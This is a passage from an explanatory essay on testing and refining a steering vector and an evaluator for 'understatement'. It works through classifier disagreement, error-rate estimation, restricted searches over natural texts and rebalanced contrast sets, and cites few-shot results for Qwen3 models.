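| The rave about the wedding cake | no | −17.3 | −48 |

The two classifiers disagree only about the oven note and the regatta report. She would accept the note and reject the report, agreeing with the vector's classifier both times. She might rightly conclude that the evaluator is at fault, and mistakenly infer that the vector is sound. The vector's cosine with understatement is only 0.27. Its classifier gets these two texts right almost by accident, because shortness and boats have equal shares in the vector and cancel out, so only understatement affects the result.

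Both classifiers reject the calm letter and accept the message about the mast, so a search for disagreement would never find either text. Golan and colleagues noted this limit in their digit study, where one image may fool both models. The problem is probably worse here because the vector and the evaluator come from the same twelve texts. Her hand-built texts, which vary each attribute separately, would still reveal the error.

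The disputed texts also can't tell her how often the evaluator is wrong. Let $D$ be the event that the two classifiers disagree. The evaluator's error rate is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(D)\,P(\text{wrong} \mid D) + P(\text{not } D)\,P(\text{both wrong} \mid \text{not } D)$$

If the eight kinds of text are equally common, the first term is $\tfrac{2}{8} \times 1 = 0.25$ and the second is $\tfrac{6}{8} \times \tfrac{2}{6} = 0.25$, so the evaluator is wrong half the time. If she judged only the disputed texts, the evaluator would seem to be always wrong, and if she assumed that the classifiers are right whenever they agree, she would put its error rate at 25%. To estimate the second term, she has to judge a random sample of the texts on which the classifiers agree.

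The classifier shows which texts lie along the vector, but adding the vector to the model's activations may change something other than what those texts have in common, as the study of tool use mentioned earlier suggests.

She could avoid this problem by comparing replies. Suppose she makes one vector using the long raves as contrast examples and another using short, gushing messages about boats. She uses each vector to steer the assistant on the same few hundred requests, then reads the pairs of replies that differ most, without knowing which vector produced which reply. She should be able to reject both replies, as the people in the digit experiment could. If she had to choose between a curt reply and one that brings up a harbour, we would learn little about understatement from her choice.

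### Where the texts come from

A search that can change every word might find strings that the two classifiers score very differently but that mean nothing to her. Optimising images of digits pixel by pixel often produced similarly meaningless results, so Reznik and colleagues searched only the outputs of an image generator trained on real photographs. People classified the results consistently, although some objects were still ambiguous or hard to describe.

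For text, the simplest restriction is to search a large collection of ordinary letters and messages, which Golan and colleagues mention as an alternative to creating inputs. A language model could also write thousands of replies to realistic requests, and the woman would read only the ones on which the classifiers disagree most. This needs only the classifiers' scores, so she could include a commercial judge model whose internals she can't see. The disagreements would be milder than in an unrestricted search, but they would be about texts her assistant might actually write.

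She may hesitate over some of the texts. Reznik and colleagues asked people how confident they were and showed each person 30 images a second time to check for consistency. She could likewise judge a few texts again after a day or two to see how far she can trust her verdicts. If she keeps changing her mind about long understated letters, her own target may be vague there, and no choice of test inputs will fix that.

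### Adding the verdicts to the examples

Her verdicts can improve the example set as well as test what was learned from it. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* illustrates why with pairs of countries and cities. "Japan: Tokyo" and "France: Paris" fit both "capital" and "largest city", but "Australia: Sydney" and "Turkey: Istanbul" fit only "largest city". The paper also compares ambiguous examples with clear ones, which the table calls identifying. In one task, language models had to name the sport associated with a country, and the clear examples were distinctive national sports. The test questions were the same for both kinds of example. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

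| Model and kind of example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, ambiguous | 12.2 | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, identifying | 17.6 | 41.0 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, ambiguous | 26.5 | 26.7 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, identifying | 42.1 | 54.2 | 60.2 |

Using eight ambiguous examples instead of two improved the smaller model's score by about four points and didn't help the larger model. Two identifying examples worked better than eight ambiguous ones for both models, though for the smaller model the difference was well within the variation between runs. The ambiguous and identifying pools contained different countries and sports, so they may have differed in more than ambiguity.

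A second experiment avoids this problem. Small networks had to infer from examples whether the operation was addition, subtraction or multiplication, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by 17. The example $(0, 0) \to 0$ fits all three operations, so repeating it provides no evidence about which one is correct. The average error fell to 0.06 with eight examples that each distinguished the three operations, but was 0.13 with 32 examples of which only about eight did. The number of useful examples in the larger set varied by chance, but that probably explains only some of the difference, so the uninformative examples may have increased the error.

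A plain difference in means still gives each new text little weight. If the woman adds the calm letter to her exemplars, and the boiler telegram and the regatta report to her contrast examples, the vector's cosine with understatement rises only from 0.27 to 0.36. She can get much more from the same verdicts by averaging each kind of text first and then giving the kinds equal weight:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar a_{\text{boat notes}} + \bar a_{\text{calm letters}}\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar a_{\text{telegrams}} + \bar a_{\text{regatta reports}}\big)$$

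Half the weight on each side now belongs to short texts and half to texts about boats, so both attributes cancel. In the toy case, the vector becomes $(1.6, 0, 0)$. In practice she would want several texts of each kind, because a single calm letter would contribute half of the exemplars' average, including anything peculiar to it. The method also balances only the attributes she has identified, perhaps with the help of the disputed texts.

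With a judge model, she can add the disputed texts and her verdicts to the prompt. But the judge may not use them, just as GPT-3 kept relying on sentiment, so she has to test the judge again after each addition.

She should keep some verdicts out of the example set so that she can use them to test the rebuilt vector and evaluator. A new search may then turn up different disagreements, such as over letters of condolence or texts that report good news. Klayman and Ha note that tests can never prove a rule right unless someone can check every case. In practice, she can stop when the remaining disagreements concern texts that she would never ask her assistant to write, and a fresh random sample of its replies contains few that she would reject.
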